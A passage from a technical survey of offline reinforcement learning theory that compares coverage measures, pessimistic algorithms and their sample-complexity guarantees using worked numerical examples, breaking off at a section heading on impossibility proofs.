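This ratio is 0.36/0.9 = 0.4 in the direction (1, 0) and 0.64/0.1 = 6.4 in the direction (0, 1). Every other direction gives a value in between, so the relative condition number is 6.4. The average feature vector is (0.6, 0), and mean-feature coverage is 0.6²/0.9 = 0.4. Since the required n is proportional to C, the bound with mean-feature coverage needs a sixteenth as much data as the bound with the relative condition number.

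The gap is easiest to explain when γ = 0, because the Q-function is then the expected reward. Suppose there are 1,000 tuples and the reward noise has a standard deviation of 1. The 900 tuples with features (1, 0) determine θ₁ with a standard error of 0.033, and the other 100 determine θ₂ with a standard error of 0.1. The contributions of θ₂ to the policy's return cancel, leaving 0.6θ₁, which is estimated with a standard error of √(0.4/1000) = 0.02. The estimated reward at either pair alone has a standard error of 0.082. If a policy always visited the first pair, nothing would cancel, and its mean-feature coverage and relative condition number would both be 6.8.

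A small value of mean-feature coverage therefore guarantees an accurate estimate of the return, but not an accurate Q-function at each state-action pair. Some algorithms need accuracy at each pair, such as pessimistic value iteration, which subtracts an uncertainty penalty at each one. Its guarantee depends on a pointwise measure close to E_π[φᵀΣ_D⁻¹φ]. In the earlier example, this expectation is 0.36/0.9 + 0.64/0.1 = 6.8.

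### The same measures in a finite process

A finite process is the special case of indicator features, where φ(s, a) has one entry per state-action pair, with a 1 in the entry for (s, a) and 0 elsewhere. Every function of states and actions is linear in these features, so completeness holds automatically. Σ_D and Σ_π are diagonal matrices with the probabilities d^D(s, a) and d^π(s, a) on their diagonals, and E_π[φ] is the occupancy d^π written as a vector.

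| Measure | Formula | Two-feature example | Indicator features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrability coefficient | max d^π / d^D | infinite | max d^π / d^D |
| Inverse minimum eigenvalue | 1 / λ_min(Σ_D) | 10 | 1 / min d^D |
| Pointwise feature coverage | E_π[φᵀΣ_D⁻¹φ] | 6.8 | Σ d^π / d^D |
| Relative condition number | max_u uᵀΣ_π u / uᵀΣ_D u | 6.4 | max d^π / d^D |
| Mean-feature coverage | E_π[φ]ᵀΣ_D⁻¹E_π[φ] | 0.4 | Σ (d^π)² / d^D |

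With indicator features, the relative condition number equals C_π, so it improves on C_π only when different state-action pairs share features. Mean-feature coverage becomes E_{d^D}[(d^π/d^D)²], the average squared ratio from the analysis of a single policy, which can still be far below C_π.

The inverse minimum eigenvalue is a poor measure of coverage here. Because the rarest of N pairs has probability at most 1/N, it is at least N even if the policy being evaluated produced the data and C_π is 1. In that case, pointwise feature coverage equals N if the policy visits every pair. In general, pointwise feature coverage lies between the relative condition number and d times that number.

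### Origins and variants

The relative condition number comes from research on a learner that collects its own data. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) used it in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* to analyse natural policy gradient, which chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(φ(s, a)ᵀθ). In a simple version, each round fits a linear function φᵀw to the current policy's Q-function by least squares and then adds a multiple of w to θ. As in Kakade and Langford's work, the learner can start episodes from a chosen distribution ν, here over state-action pairs.

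Least squares makes the fit accurate on the learner's own data, and at least a fraction 1 − γ of that data comes from ν. Progress towards a comparator policy, however, depends on accuracy in the states that the comparator visits. Let ε_stat be the excess squared error from fitting w to limited data, and let κ be the relative condition number of the comparator's states, paired with random actions, against ν. The excess error in those states is then at most κ ε_stat/(1 − γ). The suboptimality bound therefore has a term proportional to √(κ ε_stat), with further factors for the number of actions and the discount, and a separate term that shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

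The condition number does not control approximation error. If no w fits the Q-function exactly, the residual is not linear in the features, and it may be much larger in the comparator's states than on the data. Limiting it requires a bound on the density ratio or a separate assumption.

If the learner can choose ν freely, κ need not be large. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that for any set of d-dimensional features, some distribution over the pairs keeps φᵀΣ_ν⁻¹φ at or below d for every pair, so no policy's relative condition number against that distribution exceeds d. In the tree of A^H action sequences, where every dataset has a density ratio of at least A^H for some policy, ten features would therefore allow a relative condition number of at most 10 for all policies. An offline dataset may still have a much larger condition number, because a behaviour policy cannot place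 the process in arbitrary states.

Mean-feature coverage appears in work on policy evaluation. Duan, Jia and Wang (2020), in *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation*, analyse fitted-Q evaluation and show that its error accumulates linearly over the steps of an episode instead of exponentially. Their bound contains a chi-square divergence restricted to the function class Q. One plus this divergence is the largest value of

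(E_{d^π}[f])² / E_{d^D}[f²]

over functions f in the class, and for a linear class this maximum equals mean-feature coverage. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound for all estimators. Mean-feature coverage thus measures how hard the evaluation problem itself is, at least for linear classes that satisfy completeness. The inverse minimum eigenvalue has no comparable support, since it can be large when evaluation is easy.

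Gabbianelli, Okolo and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for Linear MDPs*, arrived at a variant for computational reasons. They write the learning problem as a linear program in which one unknown, λ, stands for a policy's average feature vector. Gradient steps on λ would require Σ_D⁻¹, which the learner does not know. Substituting λ = Σ_D β removes the inverse, and a single tuple then gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. The target for β is Σ_D⁻¹E_π[φ], where π is the comparator, and the squared length of this vector,

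E_π[φ]ᵀ Σ_D⁻² E_π[φ],

becomes the coverage measure.

In the two-feature example, the squared-inverse measure is 0.36/0.81 = 0.44, close to mean-feature coverage. The two differ more in rare directions. If the average feature vector were (0, 0.6), mean-feature coverage would be 3.6 and the squared-inverse measure 36. In the guarantee from Gabbianelli and colleagues, the number of samples grows with the square of this measure and with 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes sixteen times as much data, but the running time grows only linearly with the number of samples. With indicator features, the squared-inverse measure is Σ (d^π/d^D)². One plus the chi-square divergence equals mean-feature coverage, not this sum, as Gabbianelli and colleagues state. If data and policy have the same distribution over N pairs, the divergence is zero and the sum is N.

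All of these results assume that the learner knows the features. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, drop this assumption for low-rank processes, where P(s′ | s, a) = φ⋆(s, a)ᵀψ⋆(s′). Their learner has a finite set of candidates for φ⋆ and another for ψ⋆, and it searches for transition models that fit the data. The suboptimality of the resulting policy is at most of order

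√( κ⋆ ω rank(Σ_D) log(|Φ||Ψ|/δ) / ((1 − γ)⁴ n) ),

where |Φ| and |Ψ| are the numbers of candidates, and κ⋆ is the relative condition number of the comparator policy under the true features φ⋆. The rank of Σ_D, also under the true features, may be smaller than d.

The data do not have to cover the directions of the wrong candidates, because in a low-rank process the average of any function over the next state is linear in the true features of the current pair. A wrong model's errors are one such function, so coverage of the true features one step earlier limits their average size. The remaining factor ω is the largest ratio of the comparator's probability for a single action to the behaviour policy's. It accounts for the action taken in the next state and does not multiply over the horizon. The guarantee is hard to use in practice because nobody can compute κ⋆ without knowing φ⋆, and Gabbianelli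 and colleagues describe the algorithm as far from efficiently implementable.

### Least-squares temporal difference learning

In numerical analysis, conditioning refers to how strongly the solution of a system of equations reacts to small errors in its coefficients. This kind of conditioning determines the accuracy of least-squares temporal difference learning, a method that finds Q^π by solving one linear system. If Q^π = φᵀθ, the consistency condition gives φ(s, a)ᵀθ = R(s, a) + γE[φ(s′, π)]ᵀθ at every pair, where φ(s′, π) averages the features over the actions that π takes in s′. Multiplying both sides by φ(s, a) and averaging over the data gives

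Aθ = b, with A = Σ_D − γE_{d^D}[φ(s, a)φ(s′, π)ᵀ] and b = E_{d^D}[φ(s, a) r].

The algorithm estimates A and b from the tuples and solves for θ. The derivation uses realizability but not completeness, so the method can work where fitted-Q evaluation fails. In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state problem, states 1 and 2 have features 1 and 2, and both lead to state 2. With equal amounts of data from each state, Σ_D = (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 and the average of φφ′ is (2 + 4)/2 = 3, so A = 2.5 − 3γ. All rewards are zero, so b = 0. At γ = 0.95, A = −0.35, and the only solution is the correct one, θ = 0.

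With estimates Â and b̂ and the resulting solution θ̂, the error is at most

‖θ − θ̂‖ ≤ ( ‖b − b̂‖ + ‖A − Â‖ ‖θ̂‖ ) / σ_min(A).

Here σ_min(A) is the smallest singular value of A, which is the smallest length A can give a unit vector. The bound depends on this value instead of coverage, and the value can be tiny even when coverage looks good. In the two-state problem, σ_min(A) = |2.5 − 3γ|. At γ = 5/6 it is zero, and every θ solves the equation. At γ = 0.83 it is 0.01, so if the rewards were noisy, solving for θ would multiply any error in b̂ by 100. Yet no density ratio exceeds 2, and the relative condition number is at most 4/2.5 = 1.6.

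This cannot happen with on-policy data, provided that d^D is a long-run distribution that π leaves unchanged. The features φ′ of the next pair then have the same distribution as the current features φ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of (φᵀu)(φ′ᵀu) is at most uᵀΣ_D u, and therefore

uᵀAu = uᵀΣ_D u − γE[(φᵀu)(φ′ᵀu)] ≥ (1 − γ) uᵀΣ_D u.

It follows that σ_min(A) is at least (1 − γ)λ_min(Σ_D). In the two-state problem, on-policy data come entirely from state 2, so A = 4(1 − γ), which is 0.68 at γ = 0.83. With off-policy data, the next features can be systematically larger than the current ones, and the two terms of A may cancel in some direction. Whether they cancel depends on the combination of data, transitions, features and discount factor. Jiang and Xie write that σ_min(A) is understood only to a very limited extent outside the on-policy case.

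σ_min(A) also depends on the units of the features. If all features are lengths, converting them from metres to centimetres multiplies the features by 100 and A by 10,000. The dataset still contains the same information, and the predictions do not change. Adding a duplicate of an existing feature makes σ_min(A) zero, also without losing information.

The minimum eigenvalue of Σ_D has the same weakness. Tripling the second feature in the two-feature example changes Σ_D to diag(0.9, 0.9), so the inverse minimum eigenvalue drops from 10 to 1.1. The relative condition number stays at 6.4, because the second diagonal entry of Σ_π also rises, from 0.64 to 5.76. More generally, replacing φ by Mφ for an invertible matrix M turns Σ_D into MΣ_D Mᵀ and Σ_π into MΣ_π Mᵀ. The ratio for a vector u under the new features equals the ratio for Mᵀu under the old ones, so the maximum is unchanged. Mean-feature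 coverage is also invariant, as are the analogous ratios for reward models, which use covariances of feature differences between two responses.

Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, add that σ_min(A) ignores where the process starts. An evaluator needs θ̂ to be accurate only in the direction of φ₀, the average feature vector at the start, since the estimated return is φ₀ᵀθ̂. Their replacement, feature-dynamics coverage, is

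C_φ = (1 − γ)² φ₀ᵀ A⁻¹ Σ_D (A⁻¹)ᵀ φ₀.

For large n, the error in the return is at most of order (V_max/(1 − γ)) √(C_φ log(1/δ)/n). The number of features does not appear in this main term because the bound concerns a single direction. Rescaling the features does not change C_φ.

The formula has an interpretation as mean-feature coverage in a simplified process. Let B be the matrix that best predicts the next features from the current ones on the data, so that φ(s′, π) ≈ Bφ(s, a). Starting from φ₀ and applying B repeatedly gives a predicted average feature vector

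μ_φ = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t B^t φ₀,

and C_φ equals μ_φᵀΣ_D⁻¹μ_φ whenever γB is small enough for the sum to converge. If the class is Bellman complete, B predicts the average next features exactly, μ_φ is the policy's true average feature vector, and C_φ is ordinary mean-feature coverage.

Without completeness, the predicted features can drift away from any that the policy would encounter. In the two-state problem, B = 3/2.5 = 1.2, so the predicted feature grows by 20% per step, while the real one never exceeds 2. Starting in state 1 with γ = 0.83, the predicted average is 0.17/(1 − 0.996) = 42.5, and C_φ is 42.5²/2.5, or about 720. The true average feature is 1.83, which would give a mean-feature coverage of only 1.3. The linear system is so sensitive there because the algorithm implicitly evaluates the policy in the simplified process, while the data cover only the real process well.

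In the bound above, σ_min(A) can still affect how large n must be and the terms that shrink faster than 1/√n. Amortila and colleagues prove a second bound without σ_min(A), in which estimates from the data replace A and Σ_D, and d + log(1/δ) replaces log(1/δ). This bound still assumes realizability. Given the starting distribution, an evaluator can compute its version of the coverage measure from the dataset, unlike C_π.

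## Guarantees when the data cover one good policy

The classical proofs assume all-policy coverage because a learner that picks the policy with the highest estimated return may pick one the data barely cover. A pessimistic learner avoids this assumption by computing a lower confidence bound on each policy's return and picking the policy with the highest bound. Poorly covered policies get low bounds, so the data need to cover only the comparator policy, an assumption known as single-policy or partial coverage.

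### Lower confidence bounds in a bandit

In a bandit there is one state and one step, so choosing a policy means choosing an action, or "arm". Let R(a) be the mean reward of arm a and R̂(a) the average of its rewards in the data. Let w(a) be a width such that, with high probability, R̂(a) is within w(a) of R(a) for every arm at once. The lower confidence bound is R⁻(a) = R̂(a) − w(a). If â is the arm with the highest lower bound and c is any comparator arm, then

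R(c) − R(â) ≤ R(c) − R⁻(â) ≤ R(c) − R⁻(c) ≤ 2w(c).

The first step holds because R⁻(â) is a valid lower bound, the second because no arm has a higher lower bound than â, and the third because R̂(c) is within w(c) of R(c). The resulting bound does not depend on w(â), the width of the chosen arm. For the arm ã with the highest average, similar reasoning gives only a bound of w(c) + w(ã). Since ã depends on the random data, a guarantee has to allow for the widest interval of any arm.

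*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) uses the term "spurious correlation" for the problem that the choice of arm and the error in its estimate depend on the same data. Suppose rewards have standard normal noise, an arm with mean reward 2 appears a million times in the data, and 100 arms with mean reward 0 appear once each. In 90% of such datasets, at least one zero-mean arm has a reward above 2, so a learner that picks the arm with the highest average reward chooses a zero-mean arm. Simultaneous 95% intervals have a half-width of 4.1 for an arm with one sample and 0.004 for the good arm. A learner that picks the arm with the highest lower bound would therefore choose a zero-mean arm only if its observed reward were above 6.

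This failure can persist as the dataset grows if the bad arm becomes rarer. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021), Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues construct a two-armed problem with rewards between 0 and 1 for every dataset size from 500 upwards. In each problem, choosing the arm with the highest average reward in the data loses nearly 0.3 in expectation. The lower-bound rule's loss is at most of order √(C log(n|A|)/n), where n is the dataset size, |A| is the number of arms and 1/C is the best arm's share of the data.

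The comparator does not have to be the best arm. If the best arm has a wide interval and the second-best a narrow one, the guarantee for the second-best may be more useful. The learner gets both guarantees without having to choose a comparator.

### Why the width is unknown in longer problems

To extend the argument to problems with several steps, the learner needs an interval for the return J(π) of each policy. The basic bound for one policy gives such an interval, with a half-width proportional to √C_π. If the learner chose the policy whose interval had the highest lower end, the same argument as before would bound its shortfall against the comparator using only the uncertainty about the comparator's return. In a bandit, the learner can compute C_π from the data, because it is one over the arm's share of the data. In longer problems, C_π depends on the unknown transition rule, so the learner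 cannot compute the interval.

Two main approaches avoid this problem. One measures uncertainty separately at each state-action pair and lets the Bellman updates add it up over time. The other keeps every value function consistent with the data and uses the lowest return among them. Neither requires the learner to know C_π, which appears only in the analysis.

### Pessimistic value iteration

The algorithm of Jin and colleagues takes the first route in a process with H steps, K logged trajectories and known features φ. It works backwards from the last step. At step h, it fits the reward plus the estimated value of the next state by regularised least squares, and then subtracts the penalty

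b_h(s, a) = β √( φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ_h⁻¹ φ(s, a) ),

where Λ_h is the sum of φφᵀ over the logged pairs at step h, plus the identity matrix. For large K this is close to (β/√K) √(φᵀΣ_D⁻¹φ), so the penalty is large in feature directions that are rare in the data. Online algorithms add the same quantity as a bonus to encourage exploration. After clipping the result to the range of possible returns, the algorithm picks the best action in each state and moves one step back.

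The scale β has to be large enough for b_h to exceed the regression error at every pair with high probability. The estimated values are then lower bounds on the learned policy's true values. This follows by induction, because a Bellman update of a lower bound is still a lower bound, and the penalty more than cancels the new regression error. Along the comparator's path, the estimate falls short by at most 2b_h at each step: b_h for the regression error and b_h for the penalty itself. Hence

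J(π_cp) − J(π̂) ≤ 2 Σ_h E_{π_cp}[ b_h(s_h, a_h) ].

This is the bandit bound 2w(c) summed over an episode. The suboptimality of the greedy policy had two parts in the earlier analysis, and the part that required coverage of the learned policy is now at most zero.

With indicator features, b_h(s, a) is β/√(N_h(s, a) + 1), where N_h(s, a) counts how often the pair appears at step h. If transitions are deterministic, the bound depends on the counts along the comparator's single trajectory. Roughly four times as many samples at those pairs would halve the bound, while more samples elsewhere would affect it only through a logarithm in β. Jin and colleagues require rewards and next states to follow the true process, but they allow the logged actions to be arbitrary, such as those of a policy that was improving during data collection.

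The chosen β is of order dH, up to logarithms, where d is the number of features. If the data cover the comparator's features in the sense of the relative condition number, the suboptimality is of order d^{3/2}H²/√K. Using a separate part of the dataset for each step lowers β to order √d·H but leaves only K/H trajectories per regression, so it improves the bound when d is larger than H. A lower bound shows that the sum Σ_h E_{π⋆}[√(φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ)] is unavoidable, since for any algorithm there is a linear process and a dataset on which the expected ratio of the suboptimality to this sum is at least a constant. The upper and lower bounds therefore differ by the factor β.

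The method relies on a strong assumption about the process, because its proof holds only if the update of every function is linear in φ, including functions outside the linear class. Jiang and Xie point out that this happens only if the rewards and transition probabilities are themselves linear in φ. Bellman completeness of the linear class isn't enough, because the algorithm subtracts a penalty from a linear function before updating it, and the penalty is the square root of a quadratic. Jiang and Xie add that with neural networks, practitioners often compute the penalty from last-layer features, a case the proof doesn't cover.

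### Bellman-consistent pessimism

*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) takes the second route, which needs no penalty at individual state-action pairs. For each policy π, the learner estimates the squared Bellman error of every function f in F, using the subtracted loss from the all-policy analysis. It keeps the functions whose estimated error is at most a threshold of order V_max² log(|F||Π|/δ)/n. These functions form the version space of π, which contains Q^π with high probability. The lowest value of J_f(π) over the version space is thus a lower bound on J(π), and the learner picks the policy with the highest bound.

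The guarantee follows from the bandit argument and the telescoping equality. The learner pays only for the gap between J(π_cp) and its lower bound. That lower bound comes from some function with a small Bellman error on the data, and coverage of the comparator keeps the error small where the comparator goes. The result is

J(π_cp) − J(π̂) ≲ (V_max/(1 − γ)) √( C log(|F||Π|/δ) / n ).

It has the same form as the all-policy bound, with the comparator's coefficient C in place of the largest one in Π. Xie and colleagues define C by how far Bellman errors can grow from one distribution to the other:

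C = max over f ∈ F of E_{d^{π_cp}}[(f − T^{π_cp} f)²] / E_{d^D}[(f − T^{π_cp} f)²].

This quantity never exceeds the comparator's density ratio. For a complete linear class, it also never exceeds the comparator's relative condition number. Jiang and Xie note that mean-feature coverage also works in the linear case.

In the two-feature example, the version space lowers the estimated return less than penalties at individual pairs do. The policy visits pairs with features (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) equally often, and γ = 0. With 1,000 tuples and a margin of two standard errors, the pointwise method lowers the estimate at each pair, and therefore the estimated return, by 0.165. The version space lowers the return by only 0.04. Decreasing θ₂ lowers the estimate at the first pair but raises it at the second, so no linear function in the version space is 0.165 below the estimate at both pairs. The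 pointwise method ignores this and subtracts the full penalty at both.

The assumptions on F are also weaker. Jiang and Xie require Q^π ∈ F for every policy π in Π, but completeness only for the comparator. For other policies, the lower bound only needs to be valid, not tight. It is valid as long as Q^π remains in the version space. Q^π does remain there even if F is incomplete for π, because it is its own Bellman update and so its estimated error stays small.

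The guarantee is still useful when the data cover the comparator only partly. Xie and colleagues split the comparator's occupancy into a part with coefficient at most some C₂ and a remainder. The first part gives a bound like the one above, and the remainder adds an error that depends on how much the functions in the version space disagree there. If the comparator spends 1% of its time at pairs absent from the data and γ = 0.9, the remainder adds at most 0.01 × (1 + γ)V_max/(1 − γ), or 19% of V_max. It adds nothing if the functions in the version space agree at those pairs. The bound holds for the best split even though the algorithm never makes one. Some earlier algorithms instead exclude pairs visited less often than a threshold, which the user has to choose without being able to test the resulting policy.

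If a single behaviour policy in Π generated the dataset, that policy has a coefficient of 1. The learned policy is therefore never much worse than the behaviour policy, even if the data cover other policies poorly.

In the linear case with few actions, the approach needs a factor of d less data than pessimistic value iteration that uses the full dataset at each step. The result is for softmax policies, which natural policy gradient produces. An earlier version of the paper used greedy policies, but its proof contained a mistake, and correcting it would have made the bound depend on the number of actions.

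### Mirror descent as a practical form

Computing a lower bound for every policy is impossible when Π is large. The practical version of Xie and colleagues starts from the uniformly random policy π₁ and alternates two steps. In round k, it finds the function f_k that minimises J_f(π_k) plus a multiple of the estimated squared Bellman error. It then updates the policy by mirror descent,

π_{k+1}(a | s) ∝ π_k(a | s) exp(η f_k(s, a)),

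where η is a step size. The output is a mixture that draws one of the policies at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end.

To see why this works, compare the comparator with π_k:

J(π_cp) − J(π_k) = (1/(1 − γ)) ( E_{d^{π_cp}}[ f_k(s, π_cp) − f_k(s, π_k) ] + E_{d^{π_cp}}[ T^{π_k} f_k − f_k ] + E_{d^{π_k}}[ f_k − T^{π_k} f_k ] ).

By telescoping, the last expectation is proportional to J_{f_k}(π_k) − J(π_k), which pessimism keeps at or below zero, up to small errors. The middle expectation is small if the data cover the comparator. The first depends on how π_k chooses actions. Making π_k greedy for f_k would control it, but the algorithm computes f_k from π_k, so it must choose π_k first. Mirror descent is a standard method for making such choices in sequence. In every state, its average shortfall against a fixed rule after K rounds is of order V_max √(log|A|/K). The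 argument works because every round weights the states by the same distribution, the comparator's.

This method needs less computation than the exhaustive search but more data. The policies are built from all the previous f_k, so the set of possible policies grows with the number of rounds, and the best error bound for a general F falls as n^(−1/5). Halving the bound then takes 32 times as much data, compared with 4 times for the exhaustive search. For linear classes, the bound falls as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes 8 times as much data, and each round is a convex quadratic problem. With neural networks, finding f_k means solving a minimax problem that is hard to tune. Jiang and Xie report that a practical implementation replaced it with ordinary temporal-difference updates, for which the guarantee does not hold.

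### Pessimism over models

Uehara and Sun apply the version-space idea to transition rules. The learner has a class of candidate models, keeps those that predict the logged next states nearly as well as the best one, and picks the policy with the highest worst-case return over the models it has kept. The only assumption about the class is that it contains the true transition rule. Completeness is unnecessary because a small error in the model directly limits the Bellman error. If Q is the value function of π in a model P̂, then Jiang and Xie show that

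|Q(s, a) − (T^π Q)(s, a)| ≤ γ V_max ‖P̂(· | s, a) − P(· | s, a)‖₁.

Maximum likelihood makes the right-hand side small on average over the data, and coverage of the comparator ensures that it is also small on average over the state-action pairs the comparator visits. The bound does not depend on the size of the policy class, since the learner estimates the model without reference to any policy. The comparator may even base its actions on the whole history.

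Realizability is a stronger assumption for models than for value functions, though, because a model has to predict the full next state, including details that don't affect reward, while a value function only has to predict returns.

When the process has structure, Uehara and Sun replace the density ratio with a smaller quantity. Besides the low-rank case, this applies to factored processes, whose state consists of several components that each depend on only a few others. Suppose there are ten binary components, each influenced only by its own previous value and the action. In the data, each component is independently 1 half the time, while the comparator keeps all ten at 1. The density ratio is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for the full state but 2 for each component, and the bound depends on the per-component ratio. They also give a Bayesian algorithm that samples models from a posterior instead of taking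 the worst one.

| Method | Coverage of the comparator | Function-class assumption | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic value iteration | (E[√(φᵀΣ_D⁻¹φ)])² | Rewards and transitions linear in known features | n^(−1/2) |
| Version space of value functions | Ratio of squared Bellman errors | All Q^π in F; completeness for the comparator | n^(−1/2) |
| Mirror descent | The same ratio, with T^{π_k} for each round's policy | Completeness for every policy the algorithm can produce | n^(−1/5); n^(−1/3) if linear |
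| Version space of models | Density ratio, or less with structure | True transition rule in the class | n^(−1/2) |

All four methods are pessimistic about the return. Jiang and Xie explain that a learner can instead be pessimistic about regret, the shortfall from the best policy, and that this can lead to a different decision. Suppose one arm's mean reward is known to lie between 0.4 and 0.5 and another's between 0.3 and 0.9. The first arm has the better worst-case return, but the second has the smaller worst-case regret, 0.2 rather than 0.5. A third option is to maximise the worst-case improvement over a fixed reference policy. The learner can always keep the reference policy, for an improvement of zero, so the policy it chooses is never worse than the reference as long as the version space contains the true model.

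### Sharp rates in finite problems

In processes with S states and no function approximation, theorists have worked out almost exactly how the amount of data required depends on coverage. Rashidinejad and colleagues measure coverage with C⋆, the concentrability coefficient of the optimal policy.

At C⋆ = 1, the data come from an optimal expert, and the learner can simply imitate that expert. Larger values allow more of the data to come from other behaviour. The aim is a single algorithm that performs as well as possible at every value of C⋆ without taking C⋆ as an input.

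In a bandit with C⋆ ≥ 2, the best possible loss is of order √(C⋆/n), and the lower-bound rule achieves it up to a logarithmic factor. When C⋆ < 2, the best arm makes up more than half of the data, so the learner can ignore the rewards and pick the most frequent arm. With C⋆ = 1.5 and n = 100, this method has an expected loss of at most 0.003, whereas √(C⋆/n) is 0.12. But when C⋆ > 2, the most frequent arm may not be the best. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no setting of the penalty makes the lower-bound rule optimal in both ranges.

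With at least two contexts the conflict disappears. The lower-bound rule then has a loss of order

√( S(C⋆ − 1)/n ) + S/n,

up to logarithms, and no algorithm can do better in the worst case. For 100 contexts and a million tuples, this is 0.0001 at C⋆ = 1 and about 0.01 at C⋆ = 2, leaving out constants. The S/n term comes from contexts in which the best action never appears in the data. Picking the most frequent action no longer works even for C⋆ slightly above 1. At C⋆ = 1.2, a context that occurs 20% of the time may contain as many bad decisions as good ones, because all the surplus data can fall in that context.

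For full decision processes, Rashidinejad and colleagues combine value iteration with count-based penalties and bound the loss by √(SC⋆/((1 − γ)⁵n)), up to logarithms. Their lower bound is of order

S/((1 − γ)²n) + √( S(C⋆ − 1)/((1 − γ)³n) ).

At γ = 0.99, the extra factor of 1/(1 − γ)² multiplies the required data by 10,000. The upper and lower bounds also differ when C⋆ is slightly above 1, because the upper bound contains C⋆ instead of C⋆ − 1. A rate of 1/n is proved only for C⋆ within about 1/n of 1, but the algorithm is conjectured to be optimal over the full range of C⋆.

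*Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) closes the gap in the horizon. Its algorithm is again pessimistic value iteration, but its penalties depend on the estimated variance of the next state's value, which is often far below the worst case. About SC/((1 − γ)³ε²) tuples suffice for an error of ε, or H⁴SC/ε² logged steps in a process with H steps, and these numbers are optimal up to logarithms for every ε, not only for very small ones. The coefficient C here is a clipped version of C⋆. For a process with H steps, it is

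C⋆_clipped = max over (s, a, h) of min{ d_h^{π⋆}(s, a), 1/S } / d_h^D(s, a).

Clipping matters when the optimal policy concentrates on a few states. Suppose there are 1,000 states and the optimal policy is always in the same one, taking the same action, and that this state-action pair makes up 10% of the data. Then C⋆ is 10 and SC⋆ is 10,000. The clipped coefficient is 0.001/0.1 = 0.01, so SC⋆_clipped is 10. This value is more sensible, because the learner only has to estimate what happens at one pair, and a tenth of the data concern it. However, the bound does not reproduce the 1/n rate for expert data.

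A single coefficient also leaves out how random the outcomes are. Ming Yin and Yu-Xiang Wang replaced it in 2021 with a sum over the whole process. With n trajectories, their bound on the suboptimality is close to

Σ_h Σ_{s,a} d_h^{π⋆}(s, a) √( Var_{s,a}[ r + V⋆_{h+1}(s′) ] / (n d_h^D(s, a)) ),

where V⋆_{h+1} is the optimal value from the next step onwards. A pair with a predictable outcome adds nothing to this sum, however rare it is, and a poorly covered pair matters in proportion to how often the optimal policy visits it. They also prove a lower bound of the same form for each individual problem, which is stronger than a lower bound for the worst problem in a class.

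The sum implies the earlier worst-case rate. Bounding d^{π⋆}/d^D by C⋆ and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality over S states and H steps bounds the sum in terms of the total variance along an episode. This total equals the variance of the total reward, which is at most H². The sum is therefore at most √(H³SC⋆/n), so H³SC⋆/ε² trajectories suffice. Each trajectory has H steps, which gives the H⁴ above.

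The gap between the best and second-best actions also affects how much data a problem needs. In a bandit, the lower-bound rule is certain to pick the best arm, with zero loss, once 2w(c) for that arm falls below the gap. Xinqi Wang, Qiwen Cui and Simon Du extended this to decision processes in 2022. If every state has a positive gap and the data cover the optimal policy, an amount of data that grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε² is enough. If every state-action pair that the optimal policy visits also appears in the data with at least some minimum probability, a fixed amount of data identifies an optimal policy exactly.

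### Games and long-run averages

Data that cover one good policy are not enough when an opponent can respond to that policy. In one example game, the row player chooses a₁ or a₂ to maximise a payoff and the column player chooses b₁ or b₂ to minimise it. The payoff is 0.5 at (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂), 1 at (a₁, b₂) and 0 at (a₂, b₁). Neither player can gain by deviating from (a₁, b₁), so it is the equilibrium. Swapping the payoffs of 1 and 0 makes (a₂, b₂) the equilibrium instead.

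Suppose the dataset contains (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂) in equal numbers. The equilibrium of either game then has a density ratio of 2, but both games produce the same data. If the row player chooses a₁ with probability p, the payoff it can guarantee falls short of 0.5 by 0.5(1 − p) in the first game and by 0.5p in the second. At least one of these shortfalls is 0.25 or more, no matter how large the dataset is.

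Qiwen Cui and Simon Du identified the missing condition in 2022. The data must cover the equilibrium and every unilateral deviation from it, meaning every pair of strategies in which at least one player keeps to the equilibrium. They showed that a pessimistic algorithm succeeds under this assumption and that learning can fail without it. As in the bandit argument, the requirement comes from the need for a tight lower bound. A strategy's value is what it earns against the opponent's best reply, so bounding that value tightly from below requires data on all replies. If both players have ten actions and the equilibrium uses one action each, unilateral coverage requires data on 19 of the 100 action pairs, whereas covering the equilibrium alone requires one pair and covering all policies requires all 100.

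The mirror-descent argument also fails in games with several states. When the opponent's replies change from round to round, so do the states the comparator visits, and the distribution that weights the states is no longer the same in every round. Jiang and Xie describe the same difficulty for policies that must be robust to uncertain transitions.

When the objective is the average reward per step over an unlimited time, the natural measure of coverage can be perfect even when the data omit a decision that matters. It compares the data with the policy's long-run distribution over states, which leaves out transient states, those that the policy passes through at the start and never returns to. Suppose one action in the starting state leads to a state with reward 1 forever and the other to a state with reward 0 forever. The optimal policy's long-run distribution lies entirely on the rewarding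 state, so a dataset from that state alone has a density ratio of 1. But the dataset has no information about which action leads there, so no learner can guarantee an average above 0.5.

With discounting, the starting state keeps a weight of at least 1 − γ in the occupancy, so C⋆ would be infinite for this dataset and reveal the problem. The weight vanishes as γ approaches 1. Matthew Zurek, Guy Zamir and Yudong Chen showed in 2025 that average-reward problems therefore need a separate assumption, that the data cover the comparator's actions in its transient states. Their guarantee otherwise depends only on properties of the comparator, such as how long it takes to reach the states it keeps visiting. Earlier guarantees for this setting also assumed that the data cover a single policy, but they required quantities such as a mixing time to be bounded for all policies.

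## Proofs that coverage is not enough

Most of the guarantees so far combine coverage with an assumption about the function class beyond realizability, usually Bellman completeness. Impossibility proofs published since 2020 show that realizability alone is not enough, even with excellent coverage. If the data cover only the optimal policy, even realizability of Q⋆ and completeness together may not be enough.

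### How an impossibility proof works

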